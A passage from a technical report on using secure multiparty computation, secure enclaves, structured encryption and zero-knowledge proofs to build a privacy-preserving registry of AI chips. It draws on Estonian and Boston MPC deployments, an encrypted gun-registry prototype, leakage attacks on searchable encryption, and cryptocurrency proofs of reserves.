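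The president did not block a revised law that gave companies more time to prepare, and the board built an unencrypted system for late 2014. It agreed only to consider MPC for future projects. Cybernetica had also won the contract for the ordinary system, so a lack of capable suppliers does not seem to explain the choice.

Cybernetica later improved the prototype and tested it on 12 rented Amazon machines. Siim reports these times and costs:

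| Location of the machines | 20,000 companies, 25 million transactions | 40,000 companies, 50 million transactions | 80,000 companies, 100 million transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region in the United States | 39 minutes, $27 | 1 hour 23 minutes, $61 | 2 hours 48 minutes, $126 |
| Two regions in Europe | 1 hour 15 minutes, $49 | 2 hours 25 minutes, $91 | 5 hours 5 minutes, $223 |
| Two regions in the United States and one in Europe | 4 hours 26 minutes, $71 | 8 hours 53 minutes, $150 | Not completed |

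Technical problems stopped the largest transatlantic test, and the company had no money to repeat it. In the other tests, running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of transactions. By analogy, matching 10 million chip transfers would take less than 20 minutes within one region and around two hours across the Atlantic. These tests used semi-honest security and a single cloud provider, while a real system would need three independent providers.

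The fast version also assumed that nobody could identify a company from the number of its trading partners. That is plausible for 80,000 Estonian companies, but not for the chip industry, where a firm that sells to 200 of the 300 holders is obviously a major supplier. A chip registry would need the slower version Cybernetica also tested, which does not rely on this assumption.

### Secure enclaves

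A secure enclave, which is a protected area inside a processor, could run the same queries at nearly the speed of an ordinary database. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it through ordinary software. It also hashes the program in the enclave and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A holder could check the signature to confirm that the enclave was running the agreed program, then send it encrypted records. With all 2 gigabytes in memory, the program could match the transfers in seconds.

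The UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic have tried an enclave for a different governance task. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the trial, which used software from the non-profit OpenMined. The institute wanted to test an AI model without showing Anthropic its questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model secret from the institute. The enclave ran only code that both had approved, and the test took less than two hours. This was a rehearsal with public stand-ins: GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a set of biology questions.

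The main weakness of enclaves is that everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone with access to the manufacturer's keys could sign false reports without having the chip. She thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on manufacturers from one country. This is a particular problem for a chip registry because the best-known enclaves come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, American companies that China would have to trust.

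Enclaves also need physical protection. In 2025, researchers published attacks that let someone with physical access to a machine defeat the protection of current enclaves. Gloria Z considers attacks on the connection between processor and memory relatively easy for a government. She is mainly concerned with enclaves inside the data centres under inspection, where the inspected party controls the building. A registry's enclave could instead be kept at a custodian's site with guards and cameras, although the custodian's staff could still attack it.

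If a single enclave holds the registry, an attacker who breaks into it can read all the records, possibly without anyone noticing. Custodians could reduce this risk by running MPC on enclaves from different manufacturers, much as Benaloh and colleagues suggest for key shares, though this would not make MPC faster.

### Finding custodians and agreeing on the questions

The Boston project took two years from first idea to first use, even though it only added numbers. According to Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), in *PETs in Practice*, the biggest burden was the time spent explaining the system and winning over employers. Once running, the system needed little maintenance.

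Estonia's study of working students involved more legal work. The data protection agency first ruled that the personal data law did not apply because the system protected people so well. The tax board then had the code audited before it would upload real tax records. Five organisations then signed an agreement, which Siim calls the first of its kind in the world. The legal work for a chip registry with a foreign government among its custodians would presumably take longer.

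The parties also have to agree on their questions in advance. In Boston, the university has to write code for any new question before a data collection session begins, and a session lasts about two weeks. Sharemind runs only calculations that every host has installed. Agreeing in advance protects holders from improper queries and suits a monthly total, but it is less suitable for an investigator who gets a tip and wants to try a new kind of search the next day.

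### Formats and errors

Private matching usually requires identical entries. If a seller writes a firm's name as "Acme Ltd" and the buyer writes "ACME Limited", their tags for the same sale will not match. Their dates may also differ, since a chip may leave the seller in September and reach the buyer in October. A registry would need standard company numbers, a fixed format for serial numbers, and a shipment number that both firms copy from the same document. Without these, honest mistakes would produce thousands of false alarms.

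Compulsory filings can be untidy, as in Massachusetts, which now requires larger employers to file workforce data that Boston University analyses using MPC. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) counted 2,294 filings from private employers, some typed and some handwritten, but the team could extract data from only 1,962. Its software compared each entry with the totals on the form, and staff corrected discrepancies of more than 20 people by hand.

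To do this, the staff had to read the forms, which they kept on computers that never went online. MPC therefore protected the data only during the analysis. A registry that lost one filing in seven, as this one did, would be useless for finding missing chips, and letting staff repair the filings would recreate the readable list.

Holders would have to catch most errors before splitting their data into shares. The Boston web form warns employers about suspicious entries, and an employer that finds a mistake can resubmit during the session. Custodians can also run hidden checks, such as testing whether a count is more than ten times last month's, and ask the holder to recheck its data.

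Sometimes the custodians can repair the hidden data themselves. In 2018, Boston University ran a similar calculation for nine companies tracking their spending with minority-owned businesses. The system could only handle numbers below about 4.3 billion, and one company had a larger figure. Lapets and colleagues fixed this mid-session by using MPC to convert everyone's shares to a larger modulus. They learned nothing about the companies' figures except that this one was over the old limit.

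## A complete encrypted registry and its measured costs

A working registry would need several of these techniques at once. The closest system that researchers have built and timed is a registry for American guns. In early 2021, Kamara, Moataz and colleagues presented a design and a prototype in *A Decentralized and Encrypted National Gun Registry*, and tested the prototype with about as many directory entries as there are guns in the United States.

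### The draft gun law

Since 1986, federal law has barred the US firearms bureau from keeping a register that links guns to their owners. When the police recover a gun, the bureau's staff trace it by searching through stacks of paper. A trace takes four to seven working days on average, and only 65 percent of requests succeed.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wanted a faster system that gun owners might tolerate. His office drafted a bill that would encourage counties to register their residents' guns in encrypted databases, and asked the cryptographer Seny Kamara of Brown University whether the idea could work. A local official would hold each county's key and could withdraw the county's records at any time. Police elsewhere could search the records, even if the official was offline for a limited period, but the bill would prohibit bulk searches.

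### The parts of the system

The design has five parts:

- A global directory gives the county in which each serial number is registered, and nothing else.
- County databases contain the full records, with each database encrypted under its own county's key.
- A server stores the directory and the databases, but it has no keys and the designers do not trust it. (Under the bill each state would run its own server. The paper treats them all as one, which covers the worst case, in which they collude.)
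- Two custodians each hold a share of the directory's key. Kamara and colleagues suggest the National Rifle Association (NRA) and the American Civil Liberties Union, which would be unlikely to collude.
- Three backups for each county hold shares of that county's key, and any two of them can stand in for the official.

### Search tokens

Structured encryption is a way to encrypt a dictionary, an index or another data structure so that a server can search it without decrypting it. In simplified form, whoever has the key K computes two keyed hashes of a serial number *x*:

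address = H(K, 1, *x*) and entry key = H(K, 2, *x*).

The server stores the entry for *x* at the address, encrypted with the entry key. To search for *x*, someone with K sends the server the address, which serves as a search token. The server looks up that entry directly and returns it, and the searcher decrypts it with the entry key. Without K, the server can't compute tokens for guessed serial numbers or read the entries it returns.

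The search is faster than private information retrieval because the server opens only one entry instead of processing the whole list.

### Following one gun through the system

Suppose a resident registers a gun. The steps are:

1. The county official encrypts the record and sends it to the server with the index entries that will make it searchable.
2. The official splits the serial number and the county's identifier into two shares and sends one to each custodian.
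3. The custodians run a garbled circuit, which combines their shares of the directory's key, combines the two shares from the official, computes the new directory entry and splits that into two shares.
4. Each custodian sends its share of the entry to the server, which combines them and stores the entry.

Neither custodian sees the serial number, the whole key or the finished entry.

Later, a police officer in another state recovers the gun and splits its serial number between the custodians. Their circuit computes a search token and an entry key, again in shares. The custodians send the token shares to the server and the key shares to the officer. The server finds and returns the encrypted entry, which the officer decrypts to learn the county.

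To get the full record, the officer runs a two-party computation with the county's official. The official supplies the county's key, and the officer supplies the query, which can be a serial number or a search such as "last name Smith, first name Jon or John". The officer receives a search token, sends it to the server and gets back the matching records, still encrypted. The officer and the official then run a second computation, which decrypts the records for the officer alone.

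The official can refuse to take part, or stop if too many records match, but never sees what the officer asked. County officials would therefore have less control over which queries are answered than Brown University's *Brown researchers explore possibilities for an ultra-secure gun registry* suggests.

If the official is offline, two of the backups supply their shares of the county's key. Together with the officer, they run a computation that reconstructs the key without revealing it and splits it into two new shares, one for a backup and one for the officer. That backup then takes the official's place in the same search and decryption steps.

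### Measurements

| Task | Result | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Find the county for one serial number | 247 milliseconds | 400 million directory entries |
| Add one record | About 264 milliseconds | Average over a batch of 10,000 |
| Retrieve 100 matching records | About 1 minute | Up to 100,000 records in the county database |
| Store the directory | 110 GB | 400 million entries |
| Store a county's search index | 1.7 GB | 100,000 records |

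Garbled circuits accounted for nearly all the time. They took 230 of the 247 milliseconds in a directory search, while the server needed less than one millisecond. Processing 100 records took a minute, and decryption took 99.5 percent of that time because the prototype decrypted the records one after another. Using the backups added about six seconds.

The average of 264 milliseconds comes from a batch that took 2,627 seconds to enter in the directory and another 15 seconds in the county database. Some batches require the official to rebuild part of the county's index, and the county database step can then take up to 220 seconds instead of 15.

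Kamara and colleagues put the retrieval time at one minute even for a county with 50 million guns, their estimate for Los Angeles, but the largest county database they tested had 100,000 records, 500 times fewer. The time may well hold, since it hardly changed between 1,000 and 100,000 records. Storage is a bigger problem, because the index grows with the square of the number of records. An index for 50 million records would take up about 425,000 GB, 250,000 times as much as one for 100,000. The county could avoid this by keeping many small indexes and searching them all.

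The estimated running costs are low. Renting a server like those in the tests cost $853 a year, and disk space for the directory cost another $461. Brown University's figure of less than $500 a year for the directory therefore seems to cover only the disk. The largest item is about $80,000 for data transfer between the custodians, which would exchange about 10 megabytes per operation over 400 million additions and 400 million searches. Disk space for California's databases would cost an estimated $1,586 a year, assuming only one record per resident and storage that grows in proportion to the number of records. None of these figures includes staff costs.

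The security proof covers only semi-honest parties. It covers an attacker who controls either the server, one custodian and one backup per county, or a single official, but not one who controls both the server and an official.

### The objection from gun owners

The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, rejected the proposal within weeks in *Hi-Tech Licensing and Registration is Still Just Licensing and Registration* (2021). It argued that any registry depends on the good faith of the officials who run it, and that encryption does not protect gun owners from people with permission to search. Limiting bulk searches would not help much, because a government that had banned a type of rifle could look up a few owners each day and frighten the rest into handing theirs in. The law could also change once the registry was full. New York City began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967, banned many semi-automatic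 models in 1991, and then used the register to notify their owners.

The designers answer that a county can leave. Kamara told Brown University that an official who no longer wanted to take part could pull a hardware key out of a laptop, after which "nothing works". Under the paper's design, that is not quite enough. Two of the three backup holders could still reconstruct the key, so at least two would also have to erase their shares. Kamara and colleagues concede that people can use privacy technology as cover to ask for more data, and they call for laws that limit what the police may collect.

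The NRA has the stronger argument, at least where the county goes along with a new law. The cryptography can stop a thief or a lone official from copying the registry, but it can't stop a legislature from changing the registry's purpose. A chip holder might similarly fear that an export-control registry would later help the government requisition chips. It is also awkward that one of the two suggested custodians wanted no registry at all.

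The bill was still a draft in August 2021, according to Brown Alumni Magazine's *aim high* (2021), and Wyden does not appear to have introduced it since. In February 2026, by contrast, senators introduced the *Gun Owner Registration Information Protection Act* (2026), which would prevent states and localities from using federal money or data to keep gun registries, according to the Office of Senator Risch (2026). That bill went to committee.

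### Estimates for 10 million chips

Applied to the invented chip registry, the gun registry's measurements give these estimates:

| Task | Calculation | Estimate for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Load all records, one after another | 10 million × 0.264 seconds = 2.64 million seconds | About 31 days |
| Store the directory | 110 GB × 10 million ÷ 400 million | 2.75 GB |
| Look up 500 seized chips | 500 × 0.247 seconds = 123.5 seconds | About 2 minutes |
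| Data between custodians during loading | 10 million × 10 MB | 100 terabytes, or about $1,000 at the paper's prices |

The month of loading is manageable because it happens only once and the custodians can divide the work. With 31 pairs of machines, it would take about a day. After that, recording a sale of 2,000 chips would take about nine minutes.

The custodians could probably load the registry much faster with an oblivious hash whose key they share. At 32 bytes per AND gate, 10 megabytes is enough for a circuit of about 300,000 gates, most of which compute keyed hashes. An oblivious hash would replace each circuit with one exponentiation per custodian. This would cut the month of loading to about 17 minutes of computing for each custodian, although nobody has measured it in a complete registry.

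A chip registry also needs a much smaller index than the county databases, because a seizure lookup needs only an exact match on the serial number. That takes one directory entry of about 275 bytes per chip, and the entry could point to a threshold-encrypted record for the custodians to open, as in a private lookup. The county databases support searches that combine names, addresses and other fields, and a single index of that kind for 10 million records would take about 17,000 GB if its size kept growing with the square of the number of records.

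### Where guns and chips differ

This arrangement would also settle who should take the county official's role. If each chip holder took it, a suspected smuggler would take part in every search of its own records and could stop the search by unplugging a key. Gun owners can't do this in the original design because the county holds the key to their records.

The directory also lets a new registration overwrite an existing entry, as when a gun owner moves to another county. That works if officials are honest, but in a chip registry, a holder could file someone else's serial number and replace the true holder in the directory. A chip registry should therefore accept a change only if both the seller and the buyer have signed the transfer.

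Chip holders are fewer and larger than gun owners, so the registry would handle bulk transfers that reveal a lot about the industry. Even if the server's operator couldn't read any serial numbers, they could count 2,000 entries changing in one afternoon and guess which deal had just closed.

The attackers would also be stronger. A foreign intelligence service could bribe one official and break into the server, a combination the security proof leaves out. If one of only two custodians cheats, there is no honest majority, so protection against malicious custodians would need the slower kind of checking. Kamara and colleagues ran all their machines in Amazon's Ohio region, whereas custodians on different continents would have to sustain about 300 megabits a second between them to match the loading time they measured.

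### What the server learns

Leakage is the information that an encrypted system reveals in normal use. The gun directory reveals to the server when someone searches for the same serial number again or changes its entry, but not the number itself. The custodians do not see these repeats. The county databases also reveal to the server how many records the official adds and which encrypted records match each query. A query that combines several search terms reveals some of the overlaps between them.

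The server's operator can also see which official filed each entry, so when a later search reaches that entry, the operator can tell which county's gun the police are asking about. In a chip registry, 500 lookups from one shipment might all reach entries that a single holder filed. A bribed employee of the operator could then warn that holder without knowing any of the serial numbers. When a chip changes hands, the operator could also link the old holder to the new one.

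Custodians could obscure this by mixing filings from many holders before passing them on, but one custodian who colluded with the server could undo the mixing. Kamara and colleagues note that every end-to-end encrypted system that avoids reading the whole database leaks something. A chip registry is small enough to read in full. Private information retrieval handled 500 lookups on a list of about that size in under a minute of server time, so speed seems a poor reason to choose structured encryption and accept its leak.

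### Attacks that use the leakage

Suppose a registry let officials search by chip model, and the server's operator could see that three encrypted search terms matched 6 million, 3 million and 1 million records. Anyone who saw those counts and had a rough idea of the three models' sales could work out which term stood for which model without breaking the encryption.

*Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring* (2026) summarises more than a decade of attacks on searchable encryption. Some match the frequency of encrypted queries to the known frequency of words. Others use the number of documents a query returns, or which documents appear together. Repeated queries can still reveal information about the searcher even when the matching documents are hidden. Researchers continue to find new targets, and *More Than You Expect!* (2026) attacks encrypted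 vector search, which looks for similar items rather than exact matches.

The attack most relevant to a real registry was on MongoDB's Queryable Encryption, a commercial database feature, released in preview in 2022, that lets customers search encrypted fields on a server that cannot read them. In *Security Analysis of MongoDB Queryable Encryption*, Gui, Paterson and Tang (2023) considered a thief who copies the encrypted data and the server's logs once, and who also has public data with similar statistics. In their test, the encrypted data were up to 3 million records from a 2013 American census survey, and the thief had the 2012 survey.

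The logs showed which encrypted records had the same value in a field, such as the same job. The attack assigned a job to each group of matching records and used the 2012 figures to calculate how likely the assignments were. It then adjusted them step by step to find a more likely combination, and later used correlations between fields to improve it. The encrypted values also revealed the originals' length, so "DJ" looked different from "Chef".

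The attack recovered 40 to 100 percent of the field values, counted by record, depending on the test. For one of the two logs, it needed only 100 to 500 queries per field. Gui and colleagues simulated the logs because loading 3 million records into the real database took three or four days.

Frequency attacks of this kind should fail on serial numbers, because each appears only once in an inventory. They are a serious threat to searches by model, country or holder, where the same few values occur millions of times. A registry could limit the damage by making only the serial number searchable, but this would still expose the pattern of queries, which is far from random in a seizure. MongoDB's *Cryptography Research Group* lists a 2024 paper by Kamara, Moataz and others that presents two attacks on dependent queries, which 500 lookups from one shipment would be.

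### Encrypted databases on sale

The technology behind the gun registry has been more successful than the bill and has led to a commercial product. Kamara and Moataz co-founded a start-up, Aroki Systems, which MongoDB bought in 2021, and their research became the foundation of MongoDB's Queryable Encryption, according to Brown CS News (2022). MongoDB launched the finished product in August 2023 (BigDATAwire, *You Can Now Query Encrypted Data, MongoDB Says*, 2023). MongoDB says that version 9.0 of its database, which Groenewold reviewed in October in *MongoDB 9.0* (2026), can also search for the beginning, end or any part of an encrypted text. An investigator could use this to find chips with similar serial numbers, but the server could then count repeated fragments.

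MongoDB now warns that Queryable Encryption protects stolen data but does not protect against attackers who stay inside the system or obtain both the database and its query logs. MongoDB also leaves operations on encrypted data out of the query log. Gui and colleagues' other attack used the log that keeps copies of the database consistent, which an operator cannot simply switch off. They saw no easy fix and suggested a major redesign.

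A registry could buy this product today, but it would get only part of what the gun design offers. The regulator, as the customer, would have the key and could read everything, so the encryption would protect the records from the hosting company but not from the regulator. The database also cannot enforce unique values in encrypted fields, so it would not stop two holders from registering the same chip. The custodians, the split key and the joint computations would still need custom software, and the closest model for it is a research prototype of 3,261 lines.

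## Zero-knowledge proofs that a holder complies

A chip holder knows its chip count, so it can prove to the regulator that it is within the limit without custodians computing on its figures. It files a commitment to the count with a zero-knowledge proof of less than a kilobyte, which the regulator can check in a few milliseconds. The closest published proposal for AI chips seems to be *Governing the Hardware Substrate*, which sketches how AI developers could use such proofs to report how much computing they have done.

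### A proof in four steps

The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. A prover has some secret data and wants to convince a verifier that a statement about them is true. Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of range proofs, define the three properties that such a proof must have:

- Completeness: an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier.
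- Soundness: a cheat has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement.
- Zero knowledge: someone without the secret could fake a record of the whole exchange that looks real, so the record cannot contain any information about the secret.

One of the simplest examples is Claus Schnorr's protocol for proving that you know a secret key. In the toy numbers used earlier, the chip maker's secret key is 5 and its public key is 8^5 modulo 103, which is 14.

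1. The maker picks a random number, 3, and sends 8^3, which is 100.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge from 0 to 16, say 2.
3. The maker replies with 3 + 2 × 5 = 13.
4. The verifier checks that 8^13 equals 100 × 14^2. Both are 30.

A maker that knows the key always passes. Someone who doesn't know it can prepare a correct reply to only one of the 17 challenges, and with keys of a realistic size the chance of guessing the challenge is negligible. The exchange reveals nothing about the key, because anyone could produce the same numbers by first choosing the challenge 2 and the reply 13, then calculating 100 as 8^13 ÷ 14^2. The exchange convinces the verifier only because the maker had to send 100 before seeing the challenge.

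A holder would rather file one proof that every regulator can check later. To do this, it uses a hash of the statement being proved and the holder's first message as the challenge, since it cannot know the hash until it has fixed both. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir transformation.

### A total of at most 150,000 chips

The holder in the running example has 70,000 chips at one site and 50,000 at another. It files a Pedersen commitment for each:

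C₁ = *g*^70,000 × *h*^*r*₁ and C₂ = *g*^50,000 × *h*^*r*₂.

The regulator multiplies the two to get a commitment to the hidden total, then divides *g*^150,000 by the result:

R = *g*^150,000 / (C₁ × C₂) = *g*^30,000 × *h*^(−*r*₁ − *r*₂).

R is a commitment to the number of chips the holder could still add, and the regulator can calculate R without learning that number. If the holder proves that the number is not negative, the total must be 150,000 or less.

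The exponents wrap around, as in the earlier toy examples, so −1 is the same as a very large positive number. The holder therefore uses a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits, here 0 and 2^32 − 1. The holder also needs a range proof for each site's count, because a negative count would lower the total, as it would in an encrypted tally.

To make a range proof for R, the holder writes 30,000 in binary, commits to each digit, and proves two things:

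- Each digit is 0 or 1. For a digit *b*, the holder also commits to 1 − *b* and proves that the product of the two is zero.
- The digits make up the number in R. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the commitments to the digits, starting from the right, then D₀ × D₁^2 × D₂^4 × … must equal R.

Done digit by digit, this takes about 4 kilobytes for one number. The usual way to shorten it comes from Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2018), in *Bulletproofs*. The holder repeatedly folds its lists of digits in half and sends two values per fold, so twice as many digits add only two values. A proof for *m* numbers of *n* digits each contains

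2(log₂ *n* + log₂ *m*) + 4

points on an elliptic curve, plus five ordinary numbers. The holder has three numbers to prove (70,000, 50,000 and 30,000) and pads them to four. With *n* = 32 and *m* = 4, the proof has 18 points and takes up 739 bytes. Bünz and colleagues needed 57 milliseconds to make a proof of that size on one core of a laptop processor, and 6.2 milliseconds to check it. A regulator could check 300 such proofs in about two seconds.

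A plain limit on the number of chips does not strictly need a zero-knowledge proof. The regulator could require every holder to use a Merkle tree with exactly 150,000 places and to fill the unused ones with empty commitments, as in the North Korean escrow. If inspectors found a chip with no place in the tree, the holder would be in breach. Range proofs are more useful if the limit applies to computing power, so that a new chip counts for more than an old one, or if the committed counts also go into a national total.

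In either case, the regulator has to know that the counts match the list of chips, because a holder could commit to 120,000 and list 160,000. The holder can prove that they match by recalculating its whole tree inside a zero-knowledge proof. That takes about 240,000 hashes, and the amount of computation depends heavily on the hash function. A proof system turns each hash into equations called constraints. SHA-256 needs about 25,000 constraints per hash, and Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, needs about 250, according to *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026). The tree would therefore need 6 billion constraints with SHA-256 or 60 million with Poseidon. But Poseidon is much newer, so cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it.

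### Signatures from the chip maker

A holder that had diverted chips might fill the gap in its list with invented serial numbers. To prevent this, the maker could sign each chip's serial number at the factory and pass the signature on with the chip. The holder would then prove that it has a valid signature for every entry, without showing the serial numbers or the signatures.

Alternatively, the maker could publish a Merkle root for all its chips, as Cankaya proposes for TSMC, and the holder could prove that each of its chips is somewhere in that tree. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) uses a proof of this kind to show that a hidden bidder is on a list of eligible bidders. For a list with room for 16.8 million entries, each proof took 103 milliseconds to make and about one millisecond to check.

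### A seized chip that is not on the list

A plain proof that a seized chip is absent from the holder's tree reveals the two serial numbers on either side of the chip's. With a zero-knowledge proof, the holder can show that the tree contains two such neighbours without revealing them or their positions. The holder must also prove, once for each root, that the tree is sorted.

Each proof of absence involves two paths through the tree. In the auction test, one path in a tree with 65,536 places took 73 milliseconds, so two should take around 150 milliseconds, and proofs for 500 seized chips would take about 75 seconds. Reading the entire list inside the proof would be far slower. *zk-X509* (2026), a system for proving facts about digital certificates, reads the whole list of revoked certificates to show that a certificate is not on it, and even a single-entry list raised the proving work by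 a third. Proofs about a credential's status can also run on small devices. *ShadowPath* (2026) tested its version on ten, including an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S25.

### Tags that expose duplicates

Two holders might list the same chip, perhaps because one has diverted its own chips and borrowed serial numbers from a friendly firm. Neither can prove on its own that their lists don't overlap, because neither has the other's list. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, notes that whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof must have all the private data that go into it.

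One-time tags avoid the problem:

1. The maker gives each chip a long random value *u*, signs it together with the serial number, and passes both on with the chip.
2. Each month, the holder hashes *u* with the date to get the chip's tag, H(*u*, month).
3. The holder files its tags with a proof that each one comes from a different chip on its committed list, and that the maker signed that chip's *u*.
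4. The registry sorts all the tags. If one appears twice, two holders have counted the same chip.

The registry cannot work out the serial number from a tag, because nobody can guess *u*. Next month's tag will look unrelated, so the registry cannot follow a chip over time either. Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments, uses similar tags, called nullifiers, to stop people from spending a coin twice.

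Custodians with a shared key could also produce matching tags, as described earlier, but a holder could give them the wrong serial number. The zero-knowledge proof in step 3 prevents that. A duplicate tag does not show which holder has the chip, so the regulator would have to ask both to open the entry. The maker knows every *u* and could recognise every tag, so the registry should not publish them. The registry would also need a cut-off date each month, or every sale would produce a false alarm. Tags for 10 million chips would take up 320 megabytes a month.

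### Choosing a proof system

Some proof systems need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers can forge proofs of false statements. For this reason, several parties usually generate the parameters together, and the setup is safe as long as at least one of them deletes its share of the secret. Under a treaty, each government could take part and delete its own share, so it wouldn't have to trust the others to delete theirs.

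Christ and colleagues measured three proof systems on a 32-digit binary range. The STARK figures in the last row come from *ZK-ACE* (2026), which used a different small statement and machine, so they are only roughly comparable with the other rows.

| Proof system | Trusted setup | Proof size | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | A new one for each kind of statement | 192 bytes | 34 ms | 4 ms |
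| BFGW with KZG | One that many statements can share | 576 bytes | 9.6 ms | 5.7 ms |
| Bulletproofs | None | 610 bytes | 6.3 ms | 1.4 ms |
| STARK | None | 339 KiB | 15 ms | 2.4 ms |

Bulletproofs are the natural choice for counts. *Bulletproofs++* shortens them by 38 percent, to 416 bytes for a 64-bit range. They work poorly for long lists because checking takes longer as the statement grows. A proof about a single SHA-256 hash took Bünz and colleagues 19 seconds to make and three quarters of a second to check.

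For statements about every chip, Groth16 produces tiny proofs, but each change to the rules would require another setup. PLONK needs only one setup for all statements up to a certain size. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), PLONK proofs were 768 bytes, compared with 256 for Groth16, and took 220 milliseconds to check. STARKs need no trusted setup and rely only on hash functions, which should withstand a quantum computer, but their proofs are hundreds of times larger. For a registry that receives 300 filings a month, a few hundred kilobytes per proof hardly matters, and avoiding an argument about who ran the setup probably matters more.

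Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, found that no family of proving systems was best on every measure. A buyer also has to check what a product protects. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) tested 15 systems and found that seven do not hide the secret data, although people commonly call them zero-knowledge systems because their proofs are short. Six fall below the usual security level of 128 bits. Only two, ProveKit and Ligetron, meet that level, hide the secret data and resist quantum computers.

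### The cost for 120,000 chips

The most useful figures for checking hidden signatures come from Google's *Benchmarks* (October 2025), which reports timings for an identity-wallet proof library on a single thread of an M4 Mac. Generating a proof about three ECDSA signatures with 256-bit keys took 38.3 milliseconds, and a proof about 32 blocks of SHA-256 hashing took 125 milliseconds. A 200-byte chip record with its random value fills four blocks, and each join in the Merkle tree takes another two, so 120,000 chips need about 720,000 blocks.

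The last row of the table uses figures from remix7531 (2026), in *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation*, for signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

| Statement about 120,000 chips | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The records belong to the filed root | 720,000 ÷ 32 × 0.125 seconds | 47 minutes |
| The maker signed every chip, with Google's library | 120,000 ÷ 3 × 0.0383 seconds | 26 minutes |
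| The maker signed every chip, with ProveKit | 120,000 × 2.35 seconds | 3.3 days |
| Every chip is in the maker's tree, as in the auction test | 120,000 × 0.103 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| The maker signed every chip with a quantum-resistant signature | 120,000 × 3.1 seconds on one RTX 5090 | 4.3 days |

With Google's library, the hashing and signatures together would take one core about 73 minutes. These figures are extrapolations from small tests. A real proof must also tie the hashes and signatures together, and *Benchmarks Report* warns that combining statements raises memory use and proving time in ways that separate tests miss. In *zk-X509*, ECDSA took four times as much work with 384-bit keys as with 256-bit keys, which would raise the 26 minutes to about 100.

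The month-long figures would be much lower, because a holder needs new signature proofs only for chips it has just acquired. For a purchase of 2,000 chips, Google's library would take about 26 seconds. The regulator has more to do at the start, when checking signature proofs for all 10 million chips would take one core about 22 hours.

The regulator could also check a random sample, such as 500 of the 120,000 entries, chosen after the holder has filed its root. The signature proofs for the sample would take about six seconds. If 1 percent of the entries were forged, the holder would have a 0.7 percent chance of escaping detection.

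### Proofs about AI training

Claims that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for AI mostly concern proofs about training or running models. IFP, an American think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive in the context of AI" when discussing claims about how developers build and use their systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Shavit's view that the proofs are too inefficient for checking training runs.

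A chip inventory is tiny compared with a training run. The records of 120,000 chips come to 24 megabytes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory, summed over the model's layers. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a step takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps at three minutes each would take about three weeks, and training a large model from scratch is a much bigger job than fine-tuning.

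The claim is becoming less true even for AI. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens (word fragments) a second on one H100.

### Proofs of solvency

Cryptocurrency exchanges provide the closest deployed counterpart to an inventory proof. In the Provisions protocol, published by Gaby Dagher and colleagues in 2015, an exchange commits to what it owes each customer and to the coins it controls, then proves that the coins cover the debts. Customers can check that the list includes their own balance. Range proofs stop the exchange from adding fake customers with negative balances. For 2 million customers, the whole proof was almost 18 gigabytes, including more than 13 for the range proofs. Bünz and colleagues calculated that their method would reduce it to about 62 megabytes.

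Cryptocurrency exchanges had little reason to prove they could repay customers until November 2022, when the large exchange FTX collapsed without enough money to do so. Several competitors then began to publish "proofs of reserves", typically a Merkle tree of customer balances and a list of the coins behind them. In 2023, Binance and OKX added zero-knowledge proofs that the balances in the tree add up correctly and that no customer's overall balance is negative.

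These proofs cover only the debts the exchange has put on its list. An exchange could leave out a large loan, or borrow coins for the day of the proof, and still pass. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors in the United States, warned investors in March 2023 that reports on reserves might miss both.

A chip holder could leave chips out of its inventory in the same way, and outsiders would be less likely to notice. Customers of an exchange have a good reason to check that their own balance is included, but nobody outside a company has a similar interest in each of its chips. The nearest equivalent would be sellers checking that buyers have listed the chips they bought.

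### Wallets, governments and standards

Google added zero-knowledge proofs to Google Wallet in 2025 to let people prove their age without revealing their date of birth, and open-sourced the library that July. A wallet has to prove that a government signed a hidden document, which is almost the same task as proving that a chipmaker signed a hidden serial number. The European Commission's 2025 design for an age-verification app also allows for such proofs. Swiss Post's voting system uses them to show that its servers have shuffled and decrypted the ballots correctly.

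Standards for zero-knowledge proofs are still at an early stage. NIST has invited submissions of these proofs as part of its call for threshold schemes. In 2025, a research group attached to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, was drafting specifications for simple proofs like Schnorr's and for the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) has set targets for systems that would prove blocks of Ethereum transactions: 128-bit security, proofs under 300 KiB, and no final compression step that relies on a trusted setup. A regulator could borrow those targets, but they don't cover chips or the wording of a legal rule.

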